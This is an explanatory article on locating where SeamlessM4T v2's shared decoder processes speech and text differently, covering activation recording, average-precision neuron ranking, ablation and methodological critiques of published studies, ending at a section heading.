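# Recording and ablating neurons to find where speech and text are processed differently in multimodal encoder-decoder models

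## What is a shared speech-text model, and what does it mean to find where the two inputs diverge?

A shared speech-text model is a neural network that accepts either a recording or a written sentence and produces text through the same final component. One such model can transcribe German speech, translate it into English, or translate German text into English. The older approach to speech translation uses one system to transcribe the speech and another to translate the transcript, so the translating system never handles sound. In a shared model, the component that writes the English has to work from both kinds of input. It is hard to tell from the output whether it processes them in the same way, because the English may be the same either way.

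Researchers record the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, for both spoken and written input. They pick out the ones that differ systematically and overwrite some of them to see what stops working. Much of the work concerns SeamlessM4T v2 Large, which Meta released in late 2023 and described in *Seamless* (2023). It has 2.3 billion parameters, takes speech in about 100 languages, and reads and writes text in 96. It can also speak its translations through a further stage, which the experiments here don't use.

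### The parts of a Transformer

SeamlessM4T v2 is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each position in a sequence. In SeamlessM4T v2, each vector holds 1,024 numbers. A position is a short slice of sound in speech and a token in text. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 256,000 entries according to the original model's paper, *SeamlessM4T* (2023).

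A layer takes the list of vectors, computes an update for each one, and passes on a list of the same length. Inside the layer, self-attention moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then takes the dot product of position *i*'s query with every position's key, turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

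outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. So a position's key governs how much weight that position gets, and its value is what it contributes. The layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, on separate slices called heads, and a final matrix, the output projection, mixes the results.

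The feed-forward network comes next and processes each position separately. In SeamlessM4T v2's decoder, it expands the 1,024 numbers to 8,192, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 1,024. A step called layer normalisation rescales the vector before each component.

An encoder is a stack of layers that takes in the whole input and returns one vector per position. A decoder is a stack of layers that generates the output one token at a time, using the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Its self-attention covers only the tokens already generated. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention component, between self-attention and the feed-forward network, that brings in information from the input. Cross-attention uses the formula above, except that the queries come from the decoder's positions while the keys and values come from the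 encoder's output.

The input reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. The cross-attention keys and values depend only on the encoder's output, so the model computes them once for each input and reuses them for every token it generates.

### Two encoders and one decoder

SeamlessM4T v2 has separate encoders for speech and text, and both feed one text decoder. The speech encoder is a Conformer, a Transformer variant with an added convolution that mixes each slice of sound with its neighbours (only earlier ones in this version, according to Hugging Face's *SeamlessM4T-v2* documentation). Meta first trained it on 4.5 million hours of audio without transcripts. The text encoder comes from a text-only translation model built on Meta's earlier NLLB project, and the shared decoder started as that model's decoder. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (*Nature*,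 2025) describes how the team joined the encoders to the decoder. Both encoders and the decoder have 24 layers each.

A length adaptor between the speech encoder and the decoder shortens the sequence by a fixed factor. It is needed because speech inputs are much longer than text inputs. In *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025) found that inputs for English-to-Spanish translation averaged just under 500 positions for speech and 31 tokens for text.

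The training objective matters for everything that follows. Meta left the text encoder's weights alone and adjusted the speech encoder and the decoder together. Two terms of the objective reward the right translation, one from speech and one from text. A third, the distillation term, compares the model with itself:

Σₜ KL[ p(next token | output so far, text) ‖ p(next token | output so far, speech) ]

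KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The term pushes the speech route towards the predictions of the text route. But no term compares the activations inside the decoder. Two routes that reach the same English words through different activations would score just as well, so the training gives some reason to expect shared processing but doesn't guarantee it.

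### One sentence, spoken and written

A shared speech-text model can receive the German sentence *Das Kind schläft im Garten* as two seconds of audio or as text, with English as the target language in both cases.

| Point in the model | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| First vectors | roughly 100 slices, computed from the energy in 80 frequency bands | a handful of tokens |
| Encoder | Conformer with its own weights | Transformer with its own weights |
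| After the encoder | adaptor shortens the sequence | sequence keeps its length |
| Decoder weights | shared | shared |
| Start of the output | tag for English | same tag for English |
| First decoder layer, self-attention | same numbers as for text | same numbers as for speech |
| Cross-attention keys and values, every layer | computed from speech encoder's output | computed from text encoder's output |
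| Rest of the decoder | may differ from text | may differ from speech |
| Result | *The child is sleeping in the garden* | *The child is sleeping in the garden* |

If both runs have written *The child is* so far, the decoder's first self-attention gives the same result in both, because those tokens are its only input. The runs diverge at the first layer's cross-attention, where the keys and values come from two different encoders. Any number computed after that may differ, and each of the 23 remaining layers has its own cross-attention keys and values.

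So the architecture determines where the difference enters the decoder, but not how far it persists. Later components might cancel it and leave only the meaning of the sentence, or they might carry a trace of sound or spelling to the last layer. The two runs also start identically in the decoder only while their outputs match. Once one run writes *is sleeping* and the other writes *sleeps*, the decoder's own tokens differ too, and a gap between the two recordings no longer comes from the speech or text input alone.

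### What counts as a neuron

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework…*, searched this decoder for neurons that respond to particular languages. An earlier version from January 2026, *Revisiting Modality Invariance…*, also looked for neurons that separate speech from text. The experiments in the two versions differ so much that a result means little unless the reader knows which version it comes from.

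Their definition of a neuron is broad. It is a single dimension of an intermediate activation: whenever a component of a layer puts out a vector, each entry in that vector is a neuron, and the number it holds for a given input and position is its activation. The definition takes in attention, feed-forward networks, layer normalisation and, in the speech encoder, convolution. An appendix to the January version of Nakai and colleagues lists the size of every component, which gives this inventory for the decoder:

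| Part of the decoder | Neurons per layer | Neurons in 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention (normalisation, queries, keys, values, output projection) | 5,120 | 122,880 |
| Cross-attention keys and values | 2,048 | 49,152 |
| Rest of cross-attention (normalisation, queries, output projection) | 3,072 | 73,728 |
| Feed-forward network (normalisation, 8,192 inner dimensions, output) | 10,240 | 245,760 |
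| Total | 20,480 | 491,520 |

Counted the same way, the speech encoder has 589,824 neurons and the text encoder has 368,640. Cross-attention keys and values make up exactly a tenth of the decoder's neurons, so they would be expected to make up the same share of a random draw from it. That share is a useful baseline when a ranking turns up far more of them. The first decoder layer also contains 7,168 neurons (all of self-attention, plus the normalisation and queries of cross-attention) whose activations are the same for speech and text as long as the English output so far is the same. If many of these neurons ranked near the top, it would most likely be because the outputs had differed.

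Many interpretability studies define neurons more narrowly, counting only the inner dimensions of the feed-forward networks. In this decoder, that definition would leave 24 × 8,192 = 196,608 neurons, or 40% of the broad inventory, and would exclude every cross-attention key and value. A search limited to feed-forward networks could detect the later effects of a difference between speech and text, but it could not find where that difference enters the decoder.

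There is still a case for the narrow definition. Feed-forward dimensions pass through a function that cuts off negative numbers in each dimension separately, so each one has its own role in the calculation. A single key dimension, however, is a somewhat arbitrary slice of what an attention head computes, because attention uses keys only through their dot products with queries, and rotating a head's keys and queries together would not change any output. The 491,520 neurons are also not independent of one another. The queries, keys and values of self-attention are three transformations of the same normalised vector, which is itself included in the count, so the broad total is best read as the number of places to measure.

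### Four tasks

The later version of the study uses four tasks, which differ in the form of the input and in the language of the output:

- **Speech-to-text translation:** German speech in, English text out.
- **Text-to-text translation:** German text in, English text out.
- **Speech recognition:** German speech in, German text out.
- **Text repetition:** German text in, the same German text out.

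The two translation tasks always output English, while the input language varies, so activations that differ between German and Japanese input should reflect the input language. In recognition and repetition, the output language changes with the input language, so the same comparison also includes activations that determine which language the decoder writes.

SeamlessM4T v2 was trained to repeat text as well as translate it. Meta treated speech recognition as translation from a language into itself, and for those examples it replaced text translation with reproducing the transcript. It gave the whole group a lower weight than translation (0.04 in the first stage of training and 0.13 in the second). Repetition and recognition share an output language, but they differ in difficulty as well as in the form of the input. Repetition is easier because the model can copy the answer from the input,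 whereas in recognition it has to work out the words from sound.

### Modality invariance, and what whole-layer comparison can say about it

Modality invariance is the claim that, past some point in the model, its internal state depends on a sentence's meaning and language, and no longer on whether the sentence arrived as speech or text. A strict reading would require the same activations for both. The later version of Nakai and colleagues' paper uses a looser idea, cross-modal language alignment, in which speech and text in one language should be represented compatibly enough for knowledge to transfer between them. This matters in practice because most of the data is text. If the decoder uses separate mechanisms for speech, what it learned from billions of written sentence pairs may help less with speech than the shared design suggests.

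Before anyone looked at single neurons in this model, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared whole layers in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* They took sentences in 30 languages from FLEURS, a collection of parallel sentences with recordings, and ran the spoken and written forms through SeamlessM4T v2 and two other models. For each layer, they averaged each sentence's vectors over its positions, which gave one matrix of sentence vectors for speech and one for text.

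They compared the matrices with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which first reduces each matrix to the directions that account for most of its variance (here 90%). It then finds the linear combinations of speech directions and of text directions that correlate most strongly across sentences. The score is the average correlation, which ranges from 0 for unrelated representations to 1 for representations that are identical up to a linear transformation.

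In SeamlessM4T v2, the similarity between speech and text fell in the earliest encoder layers and then rose. The length adaptor brought the two slightly closer, though this seemed to help only languages with a fair amount of training data. A considerable gap remained at the end. For most languages, a written sentence was closer to its written translation in at least one other language than to its own spoken version. In a plot of layer 14, written sentences grouped mainly by meaning, while spoken ones still grouped by language or language family.

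This is fairly strong evidence against the strict reading of invariance, at least up to the encoders' output. Lee, Liu and colleagues analysed only the encoders of SeamlessM4T v2, reasoning that its later parts do not take speech and text in parallel. One can still run the decoder once for each input and compare the recordings, as the neuron studies do.

SVCCA could not identify the components responsible even if someone applied it there. It gives one score for a whole set of vectors, and rotating, stretching or mixing the dimensions does not change that score. This makes it suitable for comparing models with vectors of different sizes, but it also means the score does not show which dimensions differ. These changes do affect the decoder, which multiplies the output of both encoders by the same fixed matrices. If the speech vectors were a rotated copy of the text vectors, SVCCA would give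 a perfect score, but the decoder would compute quite different keys and values from the two.

Localising the computation means finding particular neurons, in specific components and layers, whose activations separate speech from text. Researchers rank neurons by average precision, which measures how well sorting examples by a neuron's activation puts one class ahead of the other. A high rank shows only that the neuron's activation differs between speech and text, and the decoder may not use that difference. Ablation tests whether it does by overwriting the activations of chosen neurons while the model runs. If those neurons matter to how the decoder handles speech, overwriting them should damage its output from speech more than overwriting the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same components.

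## How are activations recorded and neurons ranked?

Researchers record activations by running the trained model as usual and copying each component's output. In the software library PyTorch, they can do this with a forward hook, a short function attached to one component, such as the key projection of a cross-attention layer. PyTorch calls the function whenever that component produces an output. The hook can save the output or change it before the next component receives it, so ablation needs little extra code. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) published code of this kind in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*. Their method requires no training, and they estimate that finding the top neurons for one concept in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, takes about 37 seconds on a graphics processor.

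### One number per neuron and example

A hook returns one vector per position, but ranking needs one number per example. In the January version of their study, Nakai and colleagues take the mean over positions, a step known as pooling:

sⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(x)

Here aᵢⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron *j* at position *i* for input *x*, and *n* is the number of positions. For the decoder, 1,000 spoken and 1,000 written sentences produce a table with 2,000 rows and 491,520 columns.

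Suau and colleagues used the maximum instead of the mean. Using the maximum to compare speech with text would be risky because it tends to grow with the number of positions. If a neuron produced only random noise with a standard deviation of 1, its expected maximum would be about 2.1 over 31 positions and 3.0 over 500, which are roughly the average lengths of written and spoken inputs given earlier. The neuron would seem to respond more strongly to speech only because speech inputs are longer. This problem would affect the encoders and the cross-attention keys and values, which have one vector per input position, whereas positions elsewhere in the decoder are output tokens.

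The mean removes this bias but hides brief responses. A neuron that reaches 10 at one of 31 tokens and stays at zero for the rest scores 0.32, the same as a neuron that holds 0.32 throughout.

### Average precision by hand

Average precision (AP) treats each neuron as a detector for one class, say speech. The researcher sorts all examples by the neuron's score, highest first, and goes down the list. At each speech example, precision is the share of examples so far that are speech. AP is the mean of those precisions:

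AP = (1/P) Σᵣ (positives among the first r examples) / r

*P* is the number of positive examples, and the sum runs over the ranks *r* that hold one. Suppose a neuron puts three text and three speech examples in the order T, T, T, S, S, S. The speech examples have ranks 4, 5 and 6, so its AP for speech is

(1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.38

The reverse order, S, S, S, T, T, T, gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 3 = 1.

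The lowest possible AP for these six examples is 0.38. Both the minimum and the chance level, which is the score of a neuron unrelated to modality, depend on the share of positives. In a large set that is half speech, the minimum is about 0.31 and the chance level about 0.5. If only a tenth of the examples are positive, the minimum is about 0.05 and the chance level about 0.1, so an AP of 0.5 would be high.

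With only two classes, a neuron that orders all speech inputs before all text inputs has a perfect AP for speech and the lowest possible AP for text. The top of the speech ranking and the bottom of the text ranking should therefore contain nearly the same neurons. They need not match exactly, because AP gives extra weight to the inputs a neuron places first. For example, a neuron that orders speech (S) and text (T) inputs as S, S, T, T, T, S scores 0.83 for speech and 0.48 for text, while one that orders them as S, T, S, S, T, T scores 0.81 and 0.47. The first neuron is higher in the speech ranking, but the second is lower in the text ranking. Because the overlap is so large, searching for text neurons after speech neurons mostly finds the same ones and adds no independent evidence.

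Ties between neurons are a more serious problem. AP uses only the order of the examples, so a neuron with an activation of 0.02 on every speech example and 0.01 on every text example gets the same perfect score as one with activations of 100 and 1. With six examples, all the speech examples rank above all the text examples in one of 20 possible orders, so one would expect about 24,600 of the decoder's neurons to score 1 even if none of them had anything to do with modality.

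Thousands of examples rule out such accidents, but many neurons can still tie. In the cross-attention keys and values, a small but consistent offset between the two encoders' outputs can give a neuron a perfect score of 1. If 5,000 neurons tie at 1, the choice of the "top 1,000" depends on how the sorting program orders equal values, which may be by layer. The number of selected neurons in each layer could then partly reflect the sorting. Researchers can check for this by counting the neurons that score 1, or they can break ties by the size of the gap between the classes.

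### From word senses to languages

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) first applied the method to word meanings, in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. They collected sentences for 1,641 concepts, most of them particular senses of a word, and measured every neuron's AP for each concept. Some concepts required telling apart two senses of the same word, such as a note as a reminder and a note in music. In RoBERTa-Large, a text encoder, only seven of the 221,184 neurons had an AP of at least 0.95 for a typical word sense. With so few high-scoring neurons, ties mattered little. Speech and text differ far more than two word senses do, so many more neurons may separate them perfectly and so tie.

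Suau and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of the ranking matters. They set groups of 30 neurons in GPT-2 to their typical values for the concept "man" and measured how often the model continued "The nurse said that" with *he* or *his*. The 30 neurons with the highest AP had the largest effect, and the effect tended to weaken further down the ranking. A similar test with "woman" gave the same pattern. In each test, though, one group around rank 100 had a larger effect than the trend predicted, which suggests that the top 30 excluded some useful neurons. The ranking also scores each neuron alone, so it would miss two neurons that separate the classes only in combination.

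Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to languages. For each of six languages, they treated 500 texts as positive and the 2,500 texts in the other five as negative. They replaced the maximum with the mean because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout a text, and they excluded padding (filler positions that bring inputs to equal length) from the mean. They selected the *k* = 1,000 neurons with the lowest AP as well as the 1,000 with the highest.

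The bottom group was useful for steering. Kojima and colleagues set the selected neurons to values typical of a target language and had the models generate text freely. In XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters, setting both groups raised the share of texts in the target language from 9% to 88% on average. The top group alone reached 80%, and the bottom group alone reached just under 39%. In BLOOM, another multilingual model, the bottom group alone did slightly better than the top group alone.

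Nakai and colleagues adopted both the mean and the bottom group, but the bottom group means something different with only two classes. With six languages, a neuron with a low AP for German has unusually low activations for German compared with the other five, and it need not rank near the top for any one of them. With speech and text, a low AP for speech means higher activations for text. The later version of their paper describes top neurons as excitatory and bottom neurons as inhibitory for the target language, but for modality, "inhibited by speech" and "excited by text" would describe the same observation.

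### Four ways to label the examples

AP requires a positive and a negative class, and Nakai and colleagues define these in four ways in the January version of their paper. The table uses German as the target language. The chance levels assume five languages with equal numbers of spoken and written sentences.

| Labelling | Positive examples | Negative examples | AP at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language within one modality | German speech | speech in other languages | 0.2 |
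| Language across modalities | German speech and text | speech and text in other languages | 0.2 |
| Modality | all speech | all text | 0.5 |
| Language-modality pair | German speech | all other speech and all text | 0.1 |

The first labelling works the same way for text alone. Researchers compare speech with text only afterwards, by counting the neurons that appear in both the speech list and the text list for a language.

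The second labelling is meant to find neurons that respond to German in both speech and text, but a neuron can score fairly well by responding only to German speech. If it ranked all German speech first and the remaining examples in random order, its AP would still be about 0.67. The fourth labelling, for German speech alone, has a similar weakness. A neuron that only separated speech from text would score about 0.2, twice the chance level, and one that responded to German equally in speech and text would score about 0.5. Only a score close to 1 shows that a neuron has the labelled property.

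The later version of the study keeps only the first labelling, so all results about modality-selective neurons in SeamlessM4T v2 come from the January version.

### Other ways to score a neuron

AP is one of several scores in use. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count how often a neuron is active. For each language *k*, the activation probability pₖ is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives p′ₖ, and the score is the entropy

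H = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. The method computes entropy from 100 million tokens per language and keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. A neuron that is active on one token in a million, always in French, would have an entropy of zero, so the method also requires a high activation probability in at least one language.

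In the language model LLaMA-2, setting these neurons to zero mainly harmed performance in the language they had been selected for. When Tang and colleagues used the mean activation instead of the activation probability, the damage spread to other languages. Entropy remains common in work on text, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the cut-offs matter a great deal. They also vary; *Language Arithmetics* (2025), for example, tried shares from 1% to 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) states that a neuron can also pass the test for several languages at once.

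The entropy score is meaningful only if zero separates "on" from "off". Zero does this for the inner dimensions of feed-forward networks, but not for keys and values, whose sign has no such meaning. Entropy is therefore suitable only for feed-forward neurons, not for cross-attention.

Decoder-only models raise another difficulty, since audio and text tokens can sit side by side in one input. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, sort the tokens by modality and calculate five importance scores for each neuron and modality:

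- **Prob:** the share of the modality's tokens with an activation above zero.
- **Mean:** the average activation over those tokens.
- **Max:** the highest activation.
- **Attn-Q:** an average that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention from the other tokens.
- **Attn-K:** an average that uses the same attention table in the other direction, weighting tokens by the attention they pay.

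None of the five compares one modality with another, so a neuron that is strongly active on every token can rank high for both audio and text, even though its AP would be near chance. The sorting also rests on the assumption that most information stays with the tokens of its own modality even though attention mixes them.

When Huang and colleagues set 2% of neurons to zero, the effect depended heavily on the score used to choose them. The model's performance was about 0.90 with randomly chosen neurons and 0.88 or 0.89 with neurons ranked by Prob. Ranking by Max alone lowered it to 0.66 in one case. An equal mix of Mean and Max lowered it to 0.17 when neurons could come from any layer and modality, but only to between 0.81 and 0.83 when there were quotas for layers, modalities or both. The 0.17 result is so far from the others that it needs to be replicated. Even without it, two teams could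 apply the same intervention to the same model and disagree about whether modality-specific neurons matter, just because they ranked the neurons differently.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, do compare classes. Their distinctiveness score is a neuron's mean activation for one label minus the average of its means for the other labels:

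s(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over all other labels c′

The subtraction corrects for neurons that are highly active for everything. The labels are properties such as an angry voice or a barking dog. Lin and colleagues compute the score separately from audio and from written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry", averaging only over the tokens of the clip or the description. For each, they rank the feed-forward neurons from all layers together, and they keep the neurons near the top of both rankings. Their aim is to find neurons that audio and text share, whereas the modality labelling is meant to find neurons that respond differently to the two.

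With only two labels, speech and text, distinctiveness would be the difference between two means. The score for text would be the negative of the score for speech, so one ranking would be the reverse of the other. Exact ties would be rare, but neurons with large activation values would have an advantage.

Three invented neurons show how far the scores can diverge:

| Neuron | Speech examples | Text examples | Positions above zero (speech, text) | AP for speech | Entropy | Difference of means |
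|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| B | 20, 8, 2 | 6, 4, 1 | 60%, 40% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| C | 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5%, 0% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.03 |

AP ranks A first, the difference of means ranks B first, and entropy ranks C first unless a minimum activation probability excludes it. AP is useful for finding where speech and text diverge because it works for every component and needs no boundary at zero. But it would rank a tiny, consistent difference above a large one with a few exceptions, even though the decoder may well use the large one more.

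### Whole sentences and single decoding steps

The January version gives each neuron one score for the whole sequence. In the later version, Nakai and colleagues record the decoder after 1, 6 and 11 generated tokens in the main analysis, and at four steps in between in an appendix. They argue that whole-sequence recording doesn't match how the model generates text, because each prediction depends only on the tokens so far.

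However, the decoder's self-attention cannot look ahead, so the activations at the sixth position are the same whether the decoder receives six tokens or the complete sentence, as long as the first six are identical. Recording by step differs from recording the whole sentence in how the activations are averaged. At the first position, the decoder has little information besides the encoder's output, while at the twentieth it also has much of its own translation. A neuron that distinguishes German from Japanese input only at the start would almost disappear in a whole-sentence mean, but recording by step can reveal it.

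The revisions of the study define a step in different ways. One takes the activation at the current position *t* alone. The latest takes the mean of all positions up to *t*:

sⱼ(x, t) = (1/t) Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ aᵢⱼ(x)

If a neuron's activation is 6 at the first position and 0 afterwards, its scores at steps 1, 6 and 11 are 6, 0 and 0 under the first definition, and 6, 1 and 0.55 under the second. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so even a small remainder of the early activation can separate the classes if later positions add little noise. A neuron selected at step 11 under the latest definition may therefore rank where it does because of its activation at step 1, and per-step results from different revisions aren't interchangeable.

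The language tag at the start of the output matters most for speech recognition and text repetition, where it names the same language as the input. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may add noise to the neuron selection. The running mean reduces the tag's influence at later steps but doesn't remove it. In translation into English, the tag is the same for every example, so it can't distinguish between them.

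The model computes cross-attention keys and values only once per input, so they fit neither definition. If a researcher averages them over the whole input, their AP is the same at every step, and any change in the ranking comes from other neurons.

The 7,168 neurons in the first decoder layer that the input has not yet reached can be used to check the recording. At step 1 of translation into English, each of these neurons should have the same activation for every example, so its AP should equal the chance level. Any other value would point to a mistake in the recording.

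### The sentences, the voice and the padding

The sentences come from FLEURS, the parallel collection already used in the whole-layer comparison. Their content is the same in every language, so differences in a neuron's activation between German and Japanese cannot come from differences in topic. The later version of the study uses 1,000 utterances each in German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese.

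Nakai and colleagues generated speech from the FLEURS transcripts with XTTS v2, a text-to-speech model, in a single speaker's voice, instead of using the dataset's human recordings. In human recordings, the German and Japanese examples would also differ in their speakers, rooms and microphones, and any of these might cause a high AP for German. A single synthetic voice removes these differences, so it is a good choice for comparing languages.

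Synthesised speech is less suitable for comparing speech with text. Every spoken example has the same voice and any traces the synthesiser leaves, which the written examples lack. A neuron with a perfect AP for speech could therefore be responding to speech in general or to this voice in particular. Testing whether the same neurons also separate human recordings from written sentences would help distinguish these possibilities. Nakai and colleagues list natural speech as a question for future work.

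They also listened to the synthetic audio and found it natural and intelligible except in Mandarin, where the synthesiser sometimes mispronounced a sound or added a syllable, such as *dede* for *de*. They expect this to have little effect on the results. That seems reasonable for occasional errors, although errors that occur in only one language could slightly raise the AP of neurons that react to them. The German sentences printed in the paper are in lower case and have no punctuation, unlike ordinary German text.

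The bigger concern is that Nakai and colleagues fix every spoken input at 300 slices, or six seconds at 20 milliseconds per slice, by cutting off longer recordings and padding shorter ones with zeros. A recording of 500 slices, about the average length given earlier, would lose two-fifths of its audio, while the written version stayed complete. The model might then translate only part of the spoken sentence, and the speech and text runs would differ in content as well as modality.

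Short recordings have the opposite problem because they are padded to fill the 300 slices. Kojima and colleagues left padding out of the mean because they considered it noise. Nakai and colleagues describe the padding in an appendix but don't mention excluding it from the mean. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on real speech, 0 on padding and 3 on text. If the mean includes padding, a recording that fills all 300 slices has a mean of 4, while one that fills half of them has a mean of 2, which is below the text examples. The neuron's AP would then depend on recording length. If recordings in one language tend to be shorter than in another, including the padding could also make a neuron look language-selective. This would most directly affect the speech encoder and the cross-attention keys and values, where the mean runs over input positions.

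## Where do the recordings place the difference between speech and text?

In the January version of their study of SeamlessM4T v2, Nakai and colleagues locate the encoder neurons that best separate one language from the others. In the decoder, they also locate the neurons that best separate speech from text. The second comparison is possible only in the decoder, because neither encoder receives both speech and text.

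### Language in the two encoders

In the speech encoder, the top 1,000 language-selective neurons lie roughly in layers 4 to 10 of 24, counting from 0. In the text encoder, they peak in layer 0. The later version of the study reports the same pattern and adds that some of the speech encoder's pointwise convolutions contain more of these neurons than their size would predict, while attention contains fewer. Nakai and colleagues' explanation is that script and vocabulary identify the language of a written sentence immediately, whereas the speech encoder first has to extract the language from sound. That seems right, since German and Japanese sentences share hardly any tokens.

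Text-only models have a second peak in their last layers. Kojima and colleagues found that language-selective neurons in decoder-only models are mainly in the first and last few layers, with less than 5% overlap between languages. These models generate text as well as process it, and their last layers select words in a particular language. An encoder only processes input, so it has less need for a late peak.

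Layers outside the peak may still carry information about the language. The top 1,000 neurons make up only 0.17% of the speech encoder, and many weaker neurons could together identify a language. In the whole-layer comparison by Lee, Liu and colleagues, spoken sentences still grouped by language or language family in layer 14, well past the peak.

### Speech and text in the decoder

Almost all the modality-selective neurons are in the decoder's cross-attention keys and values, where only a tenth of a random sample of neurons would be. The speech-selective neurons are spread over many layers, while the text-selective ones are concentrated in layers 0, 1, 10 and 11.

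The January version of Nakai and colleagues' paper summarises this with Gini coefficients of 0.900 for speech-to-text and 0.980 for text-to-text. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality, best known from statistics on income. It is 0 when every unit has the same amount and approaches 1 when a single unit has everything. The decoder has 13 components in each of 24 layers, which gives 312 places where a selected neuron could lie. If those places are the units, the reported values can be compared with some simple cases:

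| Distribution of 1,000 neurons over the 312 places | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole decoder | about 0.54 |
| Even over the keys and values of all 24 layers | 0.85 |
| Reported for speech-to-text | 0.900 |
| Even over the keys and values of four layers | 0.97 |
| Reported for text-to-text | 0.980 |

The random draw gives 0.54 because the feed-forward networks have eight times as many inner dimensions as any other component has neurons, and because small counts are uneven by chance. The reported values are far above 0.54 and fit the description of the two maps.

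### How much the architecture already implies

Some of this concentration was predictable. Cross-attention keys and values are linear projections of the encoder's output, as in the attention code of fairseq, an open-source library for training sequence models. If h̄ is the encoder's output averaged over all positions, the score of a key or value neuron *j* is therefore

sⱼ = wⱼ · h̄ + bⱼ

where wⱼ and bⱼ are fixed weights. All 49,152 key and value neurons, in all 24 layers, are readings of the same 1,024 averaged numbers. If those averages differ between speech and text by a vector δ, neuron *j* differs by wⱼ · δ, which is zero only if its weights happen to be at right angles to δ. A gap between the two encoders' outputs should thus turn up in every layer's keys and values, whatever the decoder does next.

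Averaging over positions turns even a modest difference between speech and text activations into a nearly perfect AP. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between positions with a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 1 higher for speech. Its activation at one speech position would exceed its activation at one text position 76% of the time. With averages over 31 independent positions each, speech would exceed text more than 99.99% of the time. Real positions are not independent, so averaging helps less in practice. The difference could also come partly from the single synthetic voice or from padding.

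For the keys there is a further problem. Adding the same vector *c* to every key of a sentence raises all of a query's dot-product scores by q · c / √d, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights stay exactly as they were. The average of a sentence's keys is just such a shared component. The mean over positions, on which the ranking of key neurons rests, is therefore a quantity that the decoder ignores. A key neuron could separate speech from text perfectly by its mean and make no difference to what the decoder attends to. (The way its activation varies between positions does matter, but the mean hides that.)

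Values behave differently. Because attention weights add up to one, an offset shared by all of a sentence's values passes through the weighted sum unchanged and reaches the output projection matrix, which might cancel it or pass it on.

The top-1,000 list can't show whether the decoder reconciles speech and text. Keys and values reach a perfect AP first, and there are enough of them to fill the list. They could therefore make up almost all of it whether the output projections remove the offset, leaving everything after them the same for speech and text, or the offset persists in every later component. The AP of neurons after cross-attention, in the output projections and feed-forward networks, would distinguish the two cases if measured layer by layer. If the decoder reconciles speech and text, the share of those neurons with an AP above, say, 0.95 should fall with depth. The near-absence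 of other components from the list is weak evidence that they separate the two inputs less cleanly.

The map is still informative about the encoders. It shows that the decoder's fixed matrices receive different values for speech than for text, which the whole-layer comparison had left open.

### Why layers 0, 1, 10 and 11?

Layers 0, 1, 10 and 11 are an odd set of processing stages, but they are the first four when a program sorts the layer numbers as text (0, 1, 10, 11, 12, ..., 19, 2, 20, 21). If thousands of key and value neurons tied at a perfect AP and the program broke ties by name, the top 1,000 would come from the start of that order. The list would fill up in the fourth layer if each layer had between 250 and 333 perfect-scoring neurons among its 2,048 keys and values, which is quite plausible given how easily these neurons separate speech from text.

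This is a conjecture. Four layers drawn at random would match the first four in text order only once in 10,626 draws, but layers in a trained network are not random draws, and a coincidence noticed afterwards is less surprising than its odds suggest. The main problem with the conjecture is that the speech-selective neurons are spread out, when the same sorting rule should have bunched them in the same layers.

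A real difference between the layers would be at least as hard to explain. Reversing a value neuron's sign for every input, along with the matching weights in the output projection, leaves the decoder's output unchanged, but a neuron that was higher for speech is now higher for text. The same is true of reversing a key neuron and the corresponding query neuron. Whether a key or value neuron is "speech-selective" or "text-selective" therefore depends on an arbitrary sign. Training normally starts from random weights with no preferred sign, so a layer with 500 perfectly separating neurons should have about 250 of each kind, and the two maps should look alike. AP's slight asymmetry between the two classes seems far too weak to confine one of the lists to four layers.

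The most likely explanation is therefore something in the procedure, perhaps tied scores combined with a difference in how the two lists were cut off. The code that Nakai and colleagues released with the later version doesn't settle this, because that version ranks neurons only by language within speech or within text. Anyone with the January recordings could settle it quickly by counting the perfect scores in each layer. Another test would be to rename the layers 00, 01, 02 and so on and sort again. If ties are responsible, the text-selective neurons should move to layers 0 to 3.

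The text encoder's peak is worth checking in the same way, because layer 0 comes first in either order. Sorting can't easily explain the speech encoder's range, since layers 4 to 9 come last when the layer numbers are sorted as text, but layer 10 comes near the beginning.

### Language selectivity across decoding steps

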